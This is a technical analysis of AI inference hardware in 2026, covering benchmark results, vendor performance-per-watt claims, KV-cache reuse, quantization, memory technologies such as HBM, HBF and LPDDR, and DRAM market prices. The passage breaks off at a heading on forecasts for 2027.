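In the September round of MLPerf Inference, AMD placed first in both the offline and server tests for DeepSeek-R1. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that AMD used 512 MI355X chips, while Nvidia's GB300 and GB200 entries used 288. AMD's lead in total output is therefore weak evidence about how the individual chips compare.

AgentX allows a closer comparison between Nvidia's GB300 rack and Google's TPU v7. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) published Google's first results in November. On Qwen3.5, a Chinese open model, TPU v7 beat the GB300 at every speed when both used 8-bit numbers. On a much larger model, Kimi K3, the two were competitive. The article is less consistent about Qwen3.5 when Nvidia uses 4-bit numbers and Google uses 8-bit ones. Its opening summary describes parity, but a later section puts Nvidia's first entry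 in response at 1.64 times worse per dollar across most of the curve. All the cost comparisons use what Google's outside customers pay, not Google's own costs.

Nvidia also sells the GPUs of its GB200 and GB300 racks in smaller servers, usually eight to a machine. On the model MiniMax M3, these servers delivered more per dollar than the racks. Quilici and colleagues explain that the software that directs requests to the right chips can become a bottleneck, and that nobody had yet tuned the code for spreading this model across many chips. So JPR's claim doesn't mean that a rack will outperform a smaller machine on every model.

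AMD's Helios rack had no AgentX result in early November, though AMD has committed to submitting one this year, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026) reports AMD's claim that the MI455X, the chip in Helios, produces 21,333 tokens a second on DeepSeek-R1, up to 30% more than Vera Rubin. That is an offline result, so it doesn't show how the chip performs when users are waiting.

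Google's AgentX results cover TPU v7 but not its two 2026 generations. Shan and colleagues listed SambaNova's chips and Amazon's Trainium2 and Trainium3 as still to come. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX has no published curve for large models.

### Checking the 3,400 tokens a second

The LPX figure that Mitchell cited is the speed of a single reply. Peddie credits the measurement to Artificial Analysis, which recorded 3,431 output tokens a second on Google's Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context.

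Gemma 4 31B is dense, so the chips must read all its weights for every token, which is 31 GB at 8 bits per weight. At 3,431 tokens a second, that takes 106 terabytes a second, or 5.5 times the bandwidth of one Rubin. Precision and drafting change this figure a great deal. The table gives the traffic in terabytes a second, first without drafting and then with a draft model whose guesses let the main model produce four tokens per pass.

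| Bits per weight | One token per pass | Four tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 213 | 53 |
| 8 | 106 | 27 |
| 4 | 53 | 13 |

The draft model also adds traffic, about 3.4 terabytes a second if it has a billion 8-bit weights and generates four tokens per pass.

The KV cache would add more, but probably not much here. The speed was 3,382 tokens a second with 10,000 tokens of context, and slightly higher with 100,000. If Gemma's cache were as large as Llama 3 70B's, the longer context would have added 112 terabytes a second, so the chips must either be reading far less than that or have plenty of spare bandwidth.

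Spreading the model over more chips reduces each chip's share of the traffic but not the total. At 8 bits and without drafting, each of the 256 chips in an LPX rack would have to read 0.42 terabytes a second, about 1/46 of what one Rubin can read. The harder problem is the delay when chips exchange results. Suppose the model had 60 layers and the chips exchanged data twice in each. Even if reading and arithmetic took no time, each exchange would have to finish in 2.4 microseconds to fit within the 0.29 milliseconds per token.

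The same calculation can estimate the top speed of GPUs. Sixteen Rubins could read the 8-bit weights in 0.10 milliseconds. If each of the 120 exchanges took 2 microseconds, they would add 0.24 milliseconds, limiting the speed to about 2,900 tokens a second. At half a microsecond each, the limit would be about 6,200. LPX keeps these delays short by scheduling in advance, which may help it more here than its memory speed does.

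Nvidia probably used drafting for at least some of its results. It reports a median of 4,767 tokens a second on SPEED-Bench, a test designed for speculative decoding, and more than 5,500 on a fifth of the tasks. Plain decoding runs at much the same speed whatever the text is about, whereas drafting is faster on predictable text such as routine code.

The 3,400 figure is therefore credible, and an outside firm measured it, but it doesn't prove that a buyer needs LPX. With 4-bit weights and four tokens per pass, the main model's traffic would fit, on paper, within the bandwidth of a single Rubin. The buyer also needs to know how many people one rack can serve at that speed. If it could serve only one, each of the 256 chips would produce only 13 tokens a second.

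### Checking the thirtyfold gain per megawatt

NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, published on 24 August, compares the Vera Rubin NVL72 with the GB300 NVL72. A more technical NVIDIA post gives the operating point as DeepSeek V4 Pro on the AgentX sessions, at 160 tokens a second per user. NVIDIA made the measurements itself and described them as early results awaiting SemiAnalysis's review.

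The chosen speed matters because a new rack's advantage grows quickly near the old rack's limit. Suppose that at 50 tokens a second, an old rack can serve 300 users and a new one 3,000, while at 160 tokens a second, the old rack can serve only 10 and the new one 300. The new rack serves 10 times as many users at the lower speed and 30 times as many at the higher one. At a speed the old rack can't reach, the ratio of users served is infinite.

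| Model | Speed per user | Gain | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 160 tokens/s | Up to 30 times per megawatt | Nvidia |
| Kimi K3 | At least 50 tokens/s | 11 times per kilowatt | Nvidia, for MLPerf Endpoints |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Across the curve | 10 times per watt | CoreWeave |

NVIDIA (2026) published the Kimi K3 figures in November. Thirty-two Rubin GPUs produced 41,414 tokens a second using 101 kilowatts, while 48 older GPUs produced 2,210 using 60 kilowatts. MLCommons had verified the older system's result but not yet Vera Rubin's. Across the three models Nvidia submitted, Vera Rubin produced 5 to 10 times as many tokens a second per kilowatt as the older system when both handled the same number of simultaneous requests.

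These figures also depend on the power allowed for each GPU, which is 3.15 kilowatts for Rubin and 1.25 for GB300. SemiAnalysis's figures for GLM 5.3 imply about 2.1 kilowatts for a GB300 GPU. With that allowance, Vera Rubin's gain on Kimi K3 would be 19 times instead of 11, so in this case the accounting made Nvidia's new rack look worse.

CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's systems, provides the closest thing to an outside check. *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results* (Burke, 2026) reports CoreWeave's tenfold gain over "Blackwell". That generation includes both the GB200 and the GB300, so the baseline may not be the same rack.

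The gain looks much smaller for bulk work. In September's MLPerf Inference round, a 72-GPU Vera Rubin system was 95% faster than the GB300, according to HardverFokusz.hu. AMD's November claim is consistent with this. If 21,333 tokens a second per GPU is 30% more than Vera Rubin produced, Vera Rubin produced about 16,400, or 1.9 times the GB300's offline result in April. Neither figure accounts for Rubin's higher power use. Peak 4-bit arithmetic rose by a similar factor, about 2.3, but that ratio would have been a very poor predictor of the results at 50 or 160 tokens a second.

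These other tests don't refute the thirtyfold claim, because none of them used the same model at the same speed. They suggest that the claim applies at high speeds and not to the rack's performance in general. For an operator whose users are content with 50 tokens a second, there is better evidence for a gain of around tenfold. InferenceX had added Vera Rubin by November, so buyers can now use it to compare the two racks at the speed their users need.

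### Faults to look for

Like Nvidia, CoreWeave has quoted one favourable point. In July, it publicised 441,740 tokens a second on DeepSeek-R1 with 16,384 simultaneous requests. That is 27 tokens a second per request, and one request in twenty waited 5.8 seconds or more for its first token. That setting could work for a batch job but would fail the coding assistant's three-second limit.

A chip can look faster because it computes at lower precision. For GLM-5.2, Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia's 4-bit results beat TPU v7's 8-bit ones, but with some loss of quality. Companies that sell access to models make similar trade-offs. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) found that 24 of 103 hosted services scored below the same model on the firm's own machines. Faulty software can also reduce quality. Quilici and colleagues describe an error that put cached data in the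 wrong place, so that a model found the right answer in 2 of 128 trials, compared with all 128 after the repair. A test that counted only tokens would not have detected the error.

The slower system in a comparison may also be running old or neglected software. Nvidia advertises up to 80 times the throughput per megawatt of its older H200 on Kimi K3, but Quilici and colleagues say developers hadn't concentrated on tuning Kimi K3 for that generation. Software updates can change a close ranking within days. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 on performance per dollar until about 21 August, when improvements to vLLM, a widely used serving program, put the B200 ahead. AMD's own serving software is often faster than vLLM on AMD chips, but Quilici and colleagues say most AI labs don't want to use it in production because it lacks features. Buyers should therefore ask for results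 on the software their own engineers would run.

Some tests count only the chips' power. AA-AgentPerf, for example, measures the processor and its HBM but not the rack's other processors, network switches or cooling. At its launch the GB300 supported 57.5 agents per GPU and 61,400 per megawatt, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. Those figures imply 0.94 kilowatts per GPU. SemiAnalysis's figures imply 2.1 kilowatts, at which a megawatt would support about 27,000 agents. A data centre planned for 61,400 agents per megawatt would therefore run out of power with fewer than half of them running.

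## Choosing a way around the memory limit

A system that is short of memory may lack capacity, bandwidth or a quick enough way to move data between memories and chips. A remedy for one of these can make another worse. A short calculation helps to tell a lack of capacity from a lack of bandwidth:

time to read the whole memory = capacity ÷ bandwidth

An MI455X can read its full 432 GB in 18.5 milliseconds, well within the coding assistant's limit of 50 milliseconds per output token, so more capacity would let the chip serve more people. If the limit were 5 milliseconds, the chip could read only about 117 GB per token, and extra memory would help only if the chip could skip most of the stored data when generating each token.

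Ma and Patterson give rough figures for several kinds of memory, including high-bandwidth flash (HBF), a proposed stack of the flash chips that phones and laptops use for storage. The last column follows from these figures.

| Memory | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Power | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 40 W | 0.03 s |
| HBF stack | 512 GB | 1,638 GB/s | Under 80 W | 0.31 s |
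| LPDDR5 module (low-power DRAM) | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 3 W | 0.31 s |
| DDR5 module (server DRAM) | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 12 W | 1.25 s |
| Flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 50 W | 17 minutes |

### Adding HBM

Adding HBM stacks increases both capacity and bandwidth, and an operator can use them without changing the model. Space is a constraint for the designer because the stacks have to connect along the edge of the processor. Each stack also adds to power use. At 40 watts each, the MI455X's 12 stacks would use 480 watts. In slides for a panel at Stanford (2026), Ralph Wittig of AMD Research wrote that moving data, mostly sideways, can take up to 90% of HBM's power.

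Price may be the bigger obstacle. The research firm TrendForce expects HBM prices to rise 121% in 2027, according to I-Connect007. Eight stacks would then cost 47% more than 12 stacks do now. Denser DRAM won't make up for this quickly. Ma and Patterson report that quadrupling a DRAM chip's capacity used to take three to six years and now takes more than ten. Still, chips with more HBM are already on sale, and an operator who can afford them takes on few other risks.

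### Holding the model in SRAM

An operator can avoid HBM by spreading a model over enough chips to hold it in their SRAM. This eases the bandwidth limit but greatly reduces capacity. Jon Peddie Research's *SambaNova tackles AI’s memory wall* reports SambaNova's estimate that Groq used 576 chips for one speed result, because each had only 230 MiB of SRAM (about 241 MB). Together they held 139 GB, less than half of what one Rubin holds in HBM. A single Llama 3 70B conversation of 100,000 tokens would fill 136 of the Groq chips. SambaNova competes with Groq and chose the assumptions behind its estimate, but the shortage of capacity doesn't depend on them.

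More chips also exchange more messages, so the delay on each link can become the next limit. Low-latency links are one of four research directions Ma and Patterson propose, along with HBF, processing near memory, and stacking logic with memory. They suggest networks with fewer hops, even if that reduces bandwidth somewhat, and chips that write small incoming messages straight into SRAM. Switches can also add up partial results passing through them, as some of Nvidia's already do. More unusually, they suggest that a chip waiting for a late message could continue with an earlier result, or even made-up data, if the answers stayed good enough.

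Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX is in production, so this option is available now. It suits uses that need very fast replies from a small model with short contexts.

### Storing the KV cache and using it again

Tensormesh, the start-up in JPR's example of shared investment, saves memory and arithmetic with software. Its engine, LMCache, keeps the KV cache after a reply instead of discarding it:

1. The software divides the input into blocks of tokens and gives each block an identifier, which depends on the block's text and on everything before it.
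2. When the GPU needs room, LMCache moves the keys and values for some blocks to the server's DRAM, to flash or to storage elsewhere on the network.
3. When another request arrives, LMCache looks for matching identifiers, starting at the beginning of the input.
4. It loads the matching blocks back into HBM, and the GPU runs prefill on the rest.

AMD contributes code to LMCache and uses it in its own cache storage system. That system moves the blocks with an open-source program that Nvidia started and AMD now helps maintain.

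Matching stops at the first difference because a token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it. If the programmer edits line 10 of the file, the software can reuse the cache for the first nine lines but not for anything after that. If an operator puts the date at the top of the standing instructions, the software can't reuse any of the cache once the date changes at midnight.

Agents make this worse, since several may read the same files in different orders. Tensormesh's CacheBlend addresses this by reusing a block wherever it appears in the input. *CacheBlend + Valkey* (Coleman, 2026) reports a test with 60 developers running five agents each on a server with four GPUs. Both versions stored caches in a shared pool of DRAM and flash.

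| | Ordinary matching | CacheBlend |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens served from cache | 71% | 82% |
| Requests that started within 2 seconds | 29% | 90% |
| First-token wait, slowest 1% of requests | 14.9 s or more | 4.1 s or more |

CacheBlend left 18% of the input to process instead of 29%, which is 38% less work, but the median wait for the first token fell 85%. The wait probably fell more than the work because requests had been queuing. With ordinary matching the GPUs were close to overloaded, and near that point a modest cut in work can remove most of the waiting. A less busy operator should expect a smaller gain. A block's stored values are only approximately right when different text comes before it, so a buyer should check the quality of the answers as well as their speed.

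Tensormesh claims savings of up to tenfold. Caching alone can cut the cost of processing input that much only if at least 90% of the input comes from the cache. Tensormesh writes that well-tuned systems regularly exceed 70%, and at 70% the input cost would fall by a factor of 3.3. Caching doesn't reduce the cost of output tokens. The company also writes that most providers already cache tokens without telling anyone, so a buyer should compare its software with ordinary caching, as Coleman does.

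### When loading beats recomputing

Loading a stored cache is quicker than running prefill again when:

cache size ÷ transfer speed < operations needed ÷ arithmetic speed

Suppose the programmer returns after lunch, and the GPU no longer holds the cache for the 21,026 tokens. The next table compares ways to restore it on an MI455X, assuming the chip runs at its peak arithmetic speed. The network speeds are 80% of the nominal rate, and the DRAM and flash speeds come from Ma and Patterson.

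| Method | Llama 3 70B (6.9 GB) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (0.075 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute | 0.71 s | 27 ms |
| Load over a 25 Gb/s network | 2.8 s | 30 ms |
| Load from one flash card | 1.7 s | 19 ms |
| Load over a 100 Gb/s network | 0.69 s | 7.5 ms |
| Load from one DDR5 module | 0.14 s | 1.5 ms |

The figure for recomputing with Llama includes attention, which adds about 0.12 seconds to the earlier estimate of 0.59. With Llama, loading the cache from the flash card is slower than recomputing it, and loading it over the faster network takes about as long as recomputing. With V4-Flash, loading is faster even from the flash card. Real chips run below their peak, which favours loading. If the MI455X reached half its peak, recomputing would take 1.4 seconds with Llama and 55 milliseconds with V4-Flash, so V4-Flash could load its cache over even the slowest link in the table without losing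 time.

Loading also gains an advantage as inputs get longer, because the work of attention grows with the square of the input's length. For 100,000 tokens, Llama's prefill takes about 5.4 seconds at peak speed, while the faster network delivers the cache in 3.3 seconds. When the two methods take the same time, loading is usually better because it leaves the chip's arithmetic units free for other requests.

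Tensormesh's test with AMD fits this pattern. According to Peddie, the company used Dell servers with eight MI355 GPUs, the model Kimi-K2.6 and 300 GB of documents. Reusing caches cut the time to first token from 3.4 seconds to under half a second. Output stayed near 48 tokens a second under load, whereas the system without Tensormesh's software lost almost 40% of its throughput. AMD's software for virtual GPU memory, which can allocate more HBM to models than the chips have, doubled the number of models the servers could run.

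### What the Tensormesh investment shows

AMD, Nvidia and CoreWeave backed the cache company Tensormesh in the same funding round, not "within months of one another", as Jon Peddie Research writes in its October summary. Tensormesh announced on 27 May 2026 that AMD Ventures, CoreWeave and Nvidia's investment arm, NVentures, had joined two venture capital firms in the $20 million round.

Executives from AMD and CoreWeave endorsed Tensormesh in that announcement, and CoreWeave's executive said its investment arm was committed to backing the work. The announcement quotes nobody from Nvidia, so the evidence for Nvidia's involvement is Tensormesh's own statement. A July release, 01net.it's *LMCache enables AMD GPUs to overflow KV cache* (2026), also mentions AMD's investment and quotes AMD's vice president of AI software.

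The timing matters because three separate decisions would be better evidence than three names in one round. The five investors also put in only $20 million between them, which AMD or Nvidia could spend on an experiment. The investment shows that rival chipmakers take cache software seriously. Peddie also infers that the constraint has moved "from compute to memory bandwidth", but cache reuse doesn't show that. Reuse mainly saves the arithmetic of prefill, and decode still has the same data to read once the cache is back in HBM. Tensormesh customers are buying storage partly because arithmetic is still expensive.

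Tensormesh's hosted service has been on sale since May, and it doesn't charge for input tokens that come from the cache. Caching suits long conversations, agents and shared documents, but does little for short questions that aren't repeated.

### Shrinking the weights and the cache

Storing weights at lower precision eases the limits on capacity, bandwidth and data movement at once. At 16 bits per weight, V4-Flash would take 568 GB, too much for any one chip discussed here, but DeepSeek's mostly 4-bit version takes about 154 GB. Patel and Singh report that the GPTQ method can compress a model with 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits per weight in a few hours of GPU time. Another method, AWQ, protects the small share of weights that affect the output most.

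The numbers that pass between layers are harder to compress. In models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few channels carry values around 100 times larger than the rest. An 8-bit scale has 256 steps, so if it covers −100 to 100, each step is about 0.8. Ordinary values of 0.1 and 0.3 would then both round to zero. SmoothQuant avoids this by dividing the large values and multiplying the matching weights by the same amount, which leaves the result unchanged.

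Changing the attention mechanism mainly shrinks the cache, but the developer normally has to build the change into the model during training, so an operator can't simply switch it on. Sharing one set of keys and values among all heads also lowers quality somewhat, according to Patel and Singh, which is why many models share them only within groups.

A smaller cache can make another remedy unnecessary. Coleman estimates that the caches of the 300 agents, at 28,000 tokens each, take up about 825 GB, or 98 KB per token. With V4-Flash, at 3.6 KB per token, the same agents would need only 30 GB. Their caches would all fit beside the model in one MI455X, with no DRAM or flash outside the chip. The operator might still want shared storage to pass caches between servers, but would no longer need it for extra space.

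### Replacing some HBM with flash

HBF has more than ten times the capacity of an HBM4 stack at about the same read bandwidth, but uses up to twice the power. Ma and Patterson propose it for weights, which don't change during inference, and for text that changes slowly, such as a database of code. Flash capacity still doubles every three years, while growth in DRAM capacity has slowed.

One HBF stack could hold three copies of V4-Flash. For a single user, each token needs 10 GB of data, which the stack could supply in 6 milliseconds. For 100 users, it would take 88 milliseconds, because their tokens together use 91% of the experts. That exceeds the coding assistant's limit of 50 milliseconds, so the operator would need a second stack for speed.

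Flash is read in whole pages of about 4,096 bytes, and each read takes thousands of nanoseconds to begin. Neither matters much for large reads, such as loading one of V4-Flash's experts, which takes up roughly 12.6 MB at 4 bits per weight, or about 3,000 consecutive pages. But a cache entry is only about 512 bytes, so reading entries from scattered places wastes seven-eighths of the bandwidth.

The delay is a problem mainly for fast replies. The model chooses its experts one layer at a time, so the chip can't request them all in advance. If each of the 43 layers waits 5 microseconds, that adds 0.2 milliseconds per token, which lengthens the MI455X's best time for one user by half. With 780 users, the step takes 8.3 milliseconds, so the extra wait would hardly matter.

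Flash also wears out with rewriting, so Ma and Patterson rule it out for caches that change with every token. Compressed attention, as in V4-Flash, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose one stack stored the cache for one request like the programmer's every second, and each part of the stack survived 10,000 rewrites. The stack would wear out in nine days with Llama 3 70B but last more than two years with V4-Flash. However, a busy prefill chip could process 37 such requests a second with V4-Flash, which would wear out the stack in three weeks.

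HBF isn't on sale. Sandisk first proposed it, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Industry Week In Review* reports that the company has joined SK hynix in trying to standardise it.

### Putting logic near the memory

Another approach is to shorten the distance data travels. Processing-in-memory puts small processors on the memory chip itself, while processing-near-memory puts the logic on a separate chip nearby, possibly underneath the memory. According to Ma and Patterson, processing-in-memory offers 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory and processing-near-memory offers 2 to 5 times, but they recommend processing-near-memory for data centres.

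Their main reason is that processors inside the memory are harder to program. Each one works on a bank of only 32 to 64 MB, so programmers have to cut the model into pieces of that size that rarely need to communicate. One of Llama 3 70B's feed-forward grids takes 470 MB at 16 bits and would span at least eight banks. Logic on a separate chip can work on 16 to 32 GB at a time. Each of V4-Flash's small experts would fit in a single bank, so mixture-of-experts models may suit processing-in-memory better than dense ones do, though the banks holding the most used experts would be busy while others sat idle.

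Manufacturing also favours a separate chip. Logic made in a memory factory is slower, uses more power and takes up space that could hold data. The balance may be different on phones, because having one user and a small model makes the software problem easier and the energy saving more valuable.

Ma and Patterson describe two ways to stack the logic. A designer can put it in the bottom layer of an ordinary HBM stack, which cuts power by a factor of two to three but leaves the bandwidth unchanged, or build a wider connection between memory and logic, which raises bandwidth as well. Either stack is hard to cool. Running the logic slowly would reduce the heat, and decode can tolerate that because it does little arithmetic for each byte.

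Qualcomm announced a design of this kind in June. Mujtaba (2026), in *Qualcomm's HBC Stacks Compute Beneath DRAM To Smash The AI Memory Wall*, reports Qualcomm's claim that it delivers six times HBM's bandwidth per watt. By Ma and Patterson's figures, HBM with the bandwidth of one Rubin uses about 470 watts, so Qualcomm's memory would use about 78 watts if the claim holds. The claim exceeds the range Ma and Patterson expect for logic on a separate chip, which is a good reason to wait for measurements.

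### Combining several kinds of memory

No single memory in these comparisons is fast, large and cheap, so suppliers have begun to combine them. SambaNova's design is the most explicit. The SN50 datasheet from SambaNova (2026) lists three levels:

| Level | Capacity per chip | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 432 MB | Data in immediate use |
| HBM2E | 64 GB | Weights of the running model and active caches |
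| DDR5 | Up to 2 TB | Stored prompt caches and other models |

The DDR5 could hold 12 models the size of V4-Flash, or the caches of about 60 Llama 3 70B conversations of 100,000 tokens. It sits on the accelerator card, and The Next Platform's *SambaNova Pits Its Engineering Against Nvidia For Agentic AI* explains that data therefore reaches the chip much faster than it would from a host server's memory. The compiler plans the transfers in advance.

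The SN50 looks weaker on bandwidth because it uses HBM2E, which is two generations older than HBM3E. Ma and Patterson give HBM2E's top speed as 461 GB/s per stack. If the chip has four 16 GB stacks, it can read at most 1.8 TB/s from them, less than a tenth of Rubin's speed. SambaNova chains operations together so that intermediate results stay on the chip, which avoids many memory reads and writes. But each decode step still has to read the weights from HBM unless the operator uses enough chips to keep them in SRAM.

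Slow memory must not delay decode. Suppose a chip reads from an HBM4 stack and a DDR5 module at the same time. The HBM is 32 times as fast, so the DDR5 can supply only 3% of the data before it becomes the bottleneck. If it supplies 10%, each token takes more than three times as long as it would with HBM alone. A good mixed system therefore depends on predicting which data the next token will need.

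Ordinary servers track which data programs use and move the rest to cheaper memory. According to another slide from the Stanford panel, the traditional policies for this can miss a performance target. A language model's weights are easier to schedule because the chip needs the layers in a fixed order, but nobody knows in advance which experts a token will need or when a user will return. Ma and Patterson still treat how to divide a model among many memory types as an open research question, and Patel and Singh expect processing-in-memory to enter such systems alongside GPUs instead of replacing them.

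### What the suppliers in JPR's summary propose

Semidynamics wants to replace HBM with cheap LPDDR. Its Gazzillion technology keeps the processor busy during long memory accesses by having many requests under way at once. Suppose each 64-byte request takes 100 nanoseconds. A chip with 100 requests under way receives 64 GB a second, and it needs about 1,560 to receive a terabyte a second. Gazzillion can therefore help a chip use all of its memory's bandwidth, but it can't increase that bandwidth.

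The remaining problem is the number of modules. By Ma and Patterson's figures, 32 LPDDR5 modules match the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack and hold over ten times as much data, but they use 96 watts instead of 40. Matching one Rubin would take about 376 modules. Newer LPDDR is faster, so a real design would need fewer. Still, the company's claim of performance comparable to Rubin is easier to believe for work that needs capacity than for fast decode. Harold also notes that LPDDR doesn't solve bandwidth or latency by itself. Semidynamics's promise of several times the memory of a conventional rack, made in a release carried by Design & Reuse, is plausible.

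Intel has made a similar choice. Udinmwen (2026), in *‘Put every prompt in its place’*, reports on its 350-watt inference card, which was announced in October and has 480 GB of LPDDR5X. Eight cards would have 3.8 TB of memory, enough for a model with a trillion 16-bit weights.

Euclyd, a Dutch start-up, proposes a custom memory instead. TechRadar's *Obscure EU AI startup outs massive chip* reports a planned 1 TB per package with 8,000 TB/s of bandwidth, and notes the lack of independent tests. Such a package could read its whole memory in an eighth of a millisecond. With a peak of 32 petaflops at low precision, its critical intensity would be only 4 operations per byte, compared with 858 for the MI455X at 8 bits. A model with 4-bit weights performs four operations per byte for a single user, so it would keep the arithmetic units busy even without batching.

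The power figures make this hard to believe. IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026) describes a rack of 32 packages that draws 125 kilowatts, or 3.9 kilowatts per package. Even if a package's memory used all 3.9 kilowatts, it would need about 50 times HBM4's bandwidth per watt, well beyond what Ma and Patterson expect from any design. The 8,000 TB/s may include memory on the processor itself, or the plan may have changed since Euclyd announced it in 2025.

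Euclyd has a working test chip, made by Samsung, that ran a complete language model in the lab. It used 4.1 picojoules for each multiplication and addition, and Euclyd expects less than 1 picojoule with a newer manufacturing process. Both figures cover only arithmetic, not memory. IO+'s *After €200M round, EUCLYD teams with FMC on sovereign AI* (2026) reports a partnership with the memory company FMC, which suggests that Euclyd is still developing its memory.

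Imagination licenses designs to chipmakers. *Imagination’s E-Series unifies graphics and AI* (Peddie, 2026) presents the company's newest design as one GPU architecture for every workload. A shared processor could save a device from copying data between a graphics unit and a separate AI unit, but it wouldn't give the device more memory or make the memory faster.

| Supplier | Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
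|---|---|---|
| Tensormesh | Reuse of stored KV caches | On sale |
| SambaNova | SRAM, HBM and DDR5 together (SN50) | Announced in February for shipment in 2026 |
| Semidynamics | LPDDR with many requests under way | Chip design sent to the factory; rack expected around mid-2028 |
| Euclyd | Custom high-bandwidth memory | Test chip running; early deliveries planned for 2027–28, full production for 2028 |
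| Imagination | One GPU for graphics and AI | Design for chipmakers to license |

Bloomberg's *Intel-Backed SambaNova Raises Cash, Touts SoftBank Chip Contract* (2026) gives the SN50's shipping date. Tensormesh's proposal is the only one of the five that a data-centre operator could certainly have bought and used in early December. The list is better evidence of what suppliers are working on than of what memory a buyer can get.

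### Matching the remedy to the work

An operator can try a lower-precision version of the model first, since it needs no new hardware and testing its answers will show whether the quality is acceptable. After that, the choice depends on the requests. Measuring the whole system again after each change also helps because, as Peddie points out, extra memory can move the bottleneck to the network, power supply, cooling or software.

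| Workload | Main shortage | Remedy to try | When it stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents or chats that return to the same text | Arithmetic for repeated prefill | Stored KV caches | The text changes near the start, or the link is too slow |
| Many long conversations at ordinary speed | Capacity | A model with compressed attention, then more HBM | The chip can no longer read the data in the time allowed per token |
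| Very fast replies from a small model | Bandwidth and link delay | SRAM across many chips | Contexts or user numbers outgrow the SRAM |
| A very large mixture-of-experts model with few users | Capacity | More HBM now; HBF if it reaches the market | Larger batches call on most of the experts |
| Many models, each in occasional use | Capacity | DDR5 beside HBM | Requests switch models too often |
| Short requests in very large batches | Arithmetic | Faster arithmetic at lower precision | Caches grow, and memory becomes the limit |
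| A small model on a phone | Energy and capacity | Lower precision now; logic in or near memory later | The model outgrows the device |

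## Testing whether memory supply sets the industry's pace

Matching the remedy to the work helps only if the operator can buy the memory, so JPR's claim that memory sets the pace also needs testing as a statement about how many AI systems the industry can build. If memory is the scarcest input, three things should follow:

- Its price rises much faster than the volume sold, because more money can't quickly produce more memory.
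- Buyers sign long contracts to be sure of getting any.
- Finished systems wait for memory, or ship with less of it than their designers intended.

Price alone would be weak evidence that memory supply sets the industry's pace. Three companies make most of the world's DRAM, and they could raise prices by leaving capacity unused. Buyers might also sign long contracts because they fear a shortage that never arrives.

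### Why HBM and ordinary DRAM compete

Makers cut the DRAM chips in an HBM stack from the same silicon wafers as the memory in phones and servers. TrendForce told a conference in Seoul on 18 November that HBM needs three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same capacity (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). A maker that produces one more gigabyte of HBM therefore gives up three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory.

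This exchange links the price of HBM to the price of ordinary DRAM. The research firm Counterpoint puts the average price of all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 at $1.90 per gigabit, and TrendForce puts the average price of HBM in 2026 at $1.67. At those prices, a batch of wafers that could become either 300 gigabits of ordinary DRAM or 100 gigabits of HBM would bring in $570 as ordinary DRAM but only $167 as HBM. TrendForce expects HBM to average $3.70 in 2027, which would raise the batch's HBM revenue to $370. HBM would have to reach $5.70 to bring in as much as ordinary DRAM does at its present price.

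So the HBM price may be rising largely because ordinary DRAM has become so profitable. *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026) reports that an analyst at the Korean broker Eugene made the same argument in October. He said the two products share production capacity, so HBM has to earn a comparable return.

AI now adds to demand for ordinary DRAM too, because agents run much of their software on general-purpose servers, which use DDR5. According to Counterpoint's figures, reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, HBM revenue nearly doubled, but its share of all DRAM revenue fell because sales of ordinary memory grew even faster. A test of JPR's claim should therefore cover the whole DRAM market, since the shortage is in factory capacity for DRAM of any kind.

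### Prices and volumes in 2026

TrendForce puts DRAM revenue in the third quarter at $192.6 billion, 24.5% more than in the second. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) gives the split:

| Maker | Revenue | Change on the quarter | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $72.8 billion | +19.4% | 37.8% |
| SK hynix | $55.3 billion | +43.4% | 28.7% |
| Micron | $39.8 billion | +10.4% | 20.6% |

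The three together hold 87%. Nanya, a much smaller Taiwanese maker of older kinds of DRAM, grew by 60% because buyers turned to it for products those three are abandoning.

Counterpoint finds that revenue rose 369% in a year, while shipments rose only about 4%. TechRadar compares the 4% with the annual rise in revenue but also describes it as growth "in the quarter". Memory passes the price test whichever period the 4% covers. If it is annual, the average price rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier. If it is quarterly, TrendForce's figure for revenue growth implies that prices rose about 20% in three months.

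Prices for individual products are less uniform. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) gives TrendForce's August estimates of quarter-to-quarter changes in 2026 contract prices. The last column is a forecast.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server DDR5 | +93–98% | +53–58% | +13–18% | +3–8% |
| LPDDR5X | +58–85% | +80–85% | +8–13% | +0–5% |
| HBM4 | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

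HBM4's price stayed flat during the 2026 shortage because buyers and makers negotiate most HBM contracts a year ahead. The shortage appears in the 2027 prices instead, so someone who looked only at HBM4's 2026 price would miss it.

The middle row is bad news for suppliers that hope to replace HBM with cheaper memory. The price of LPDDR5X at least tripled in the first three quarters, while the price of HBM4 didn't change. Semidynamics and Intel both chose LPDDR partly for its lower cost. That advantage shrank considerably in 2026, although the expected rise in HBM prices may restore some of it.

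### Forecasts for 2027

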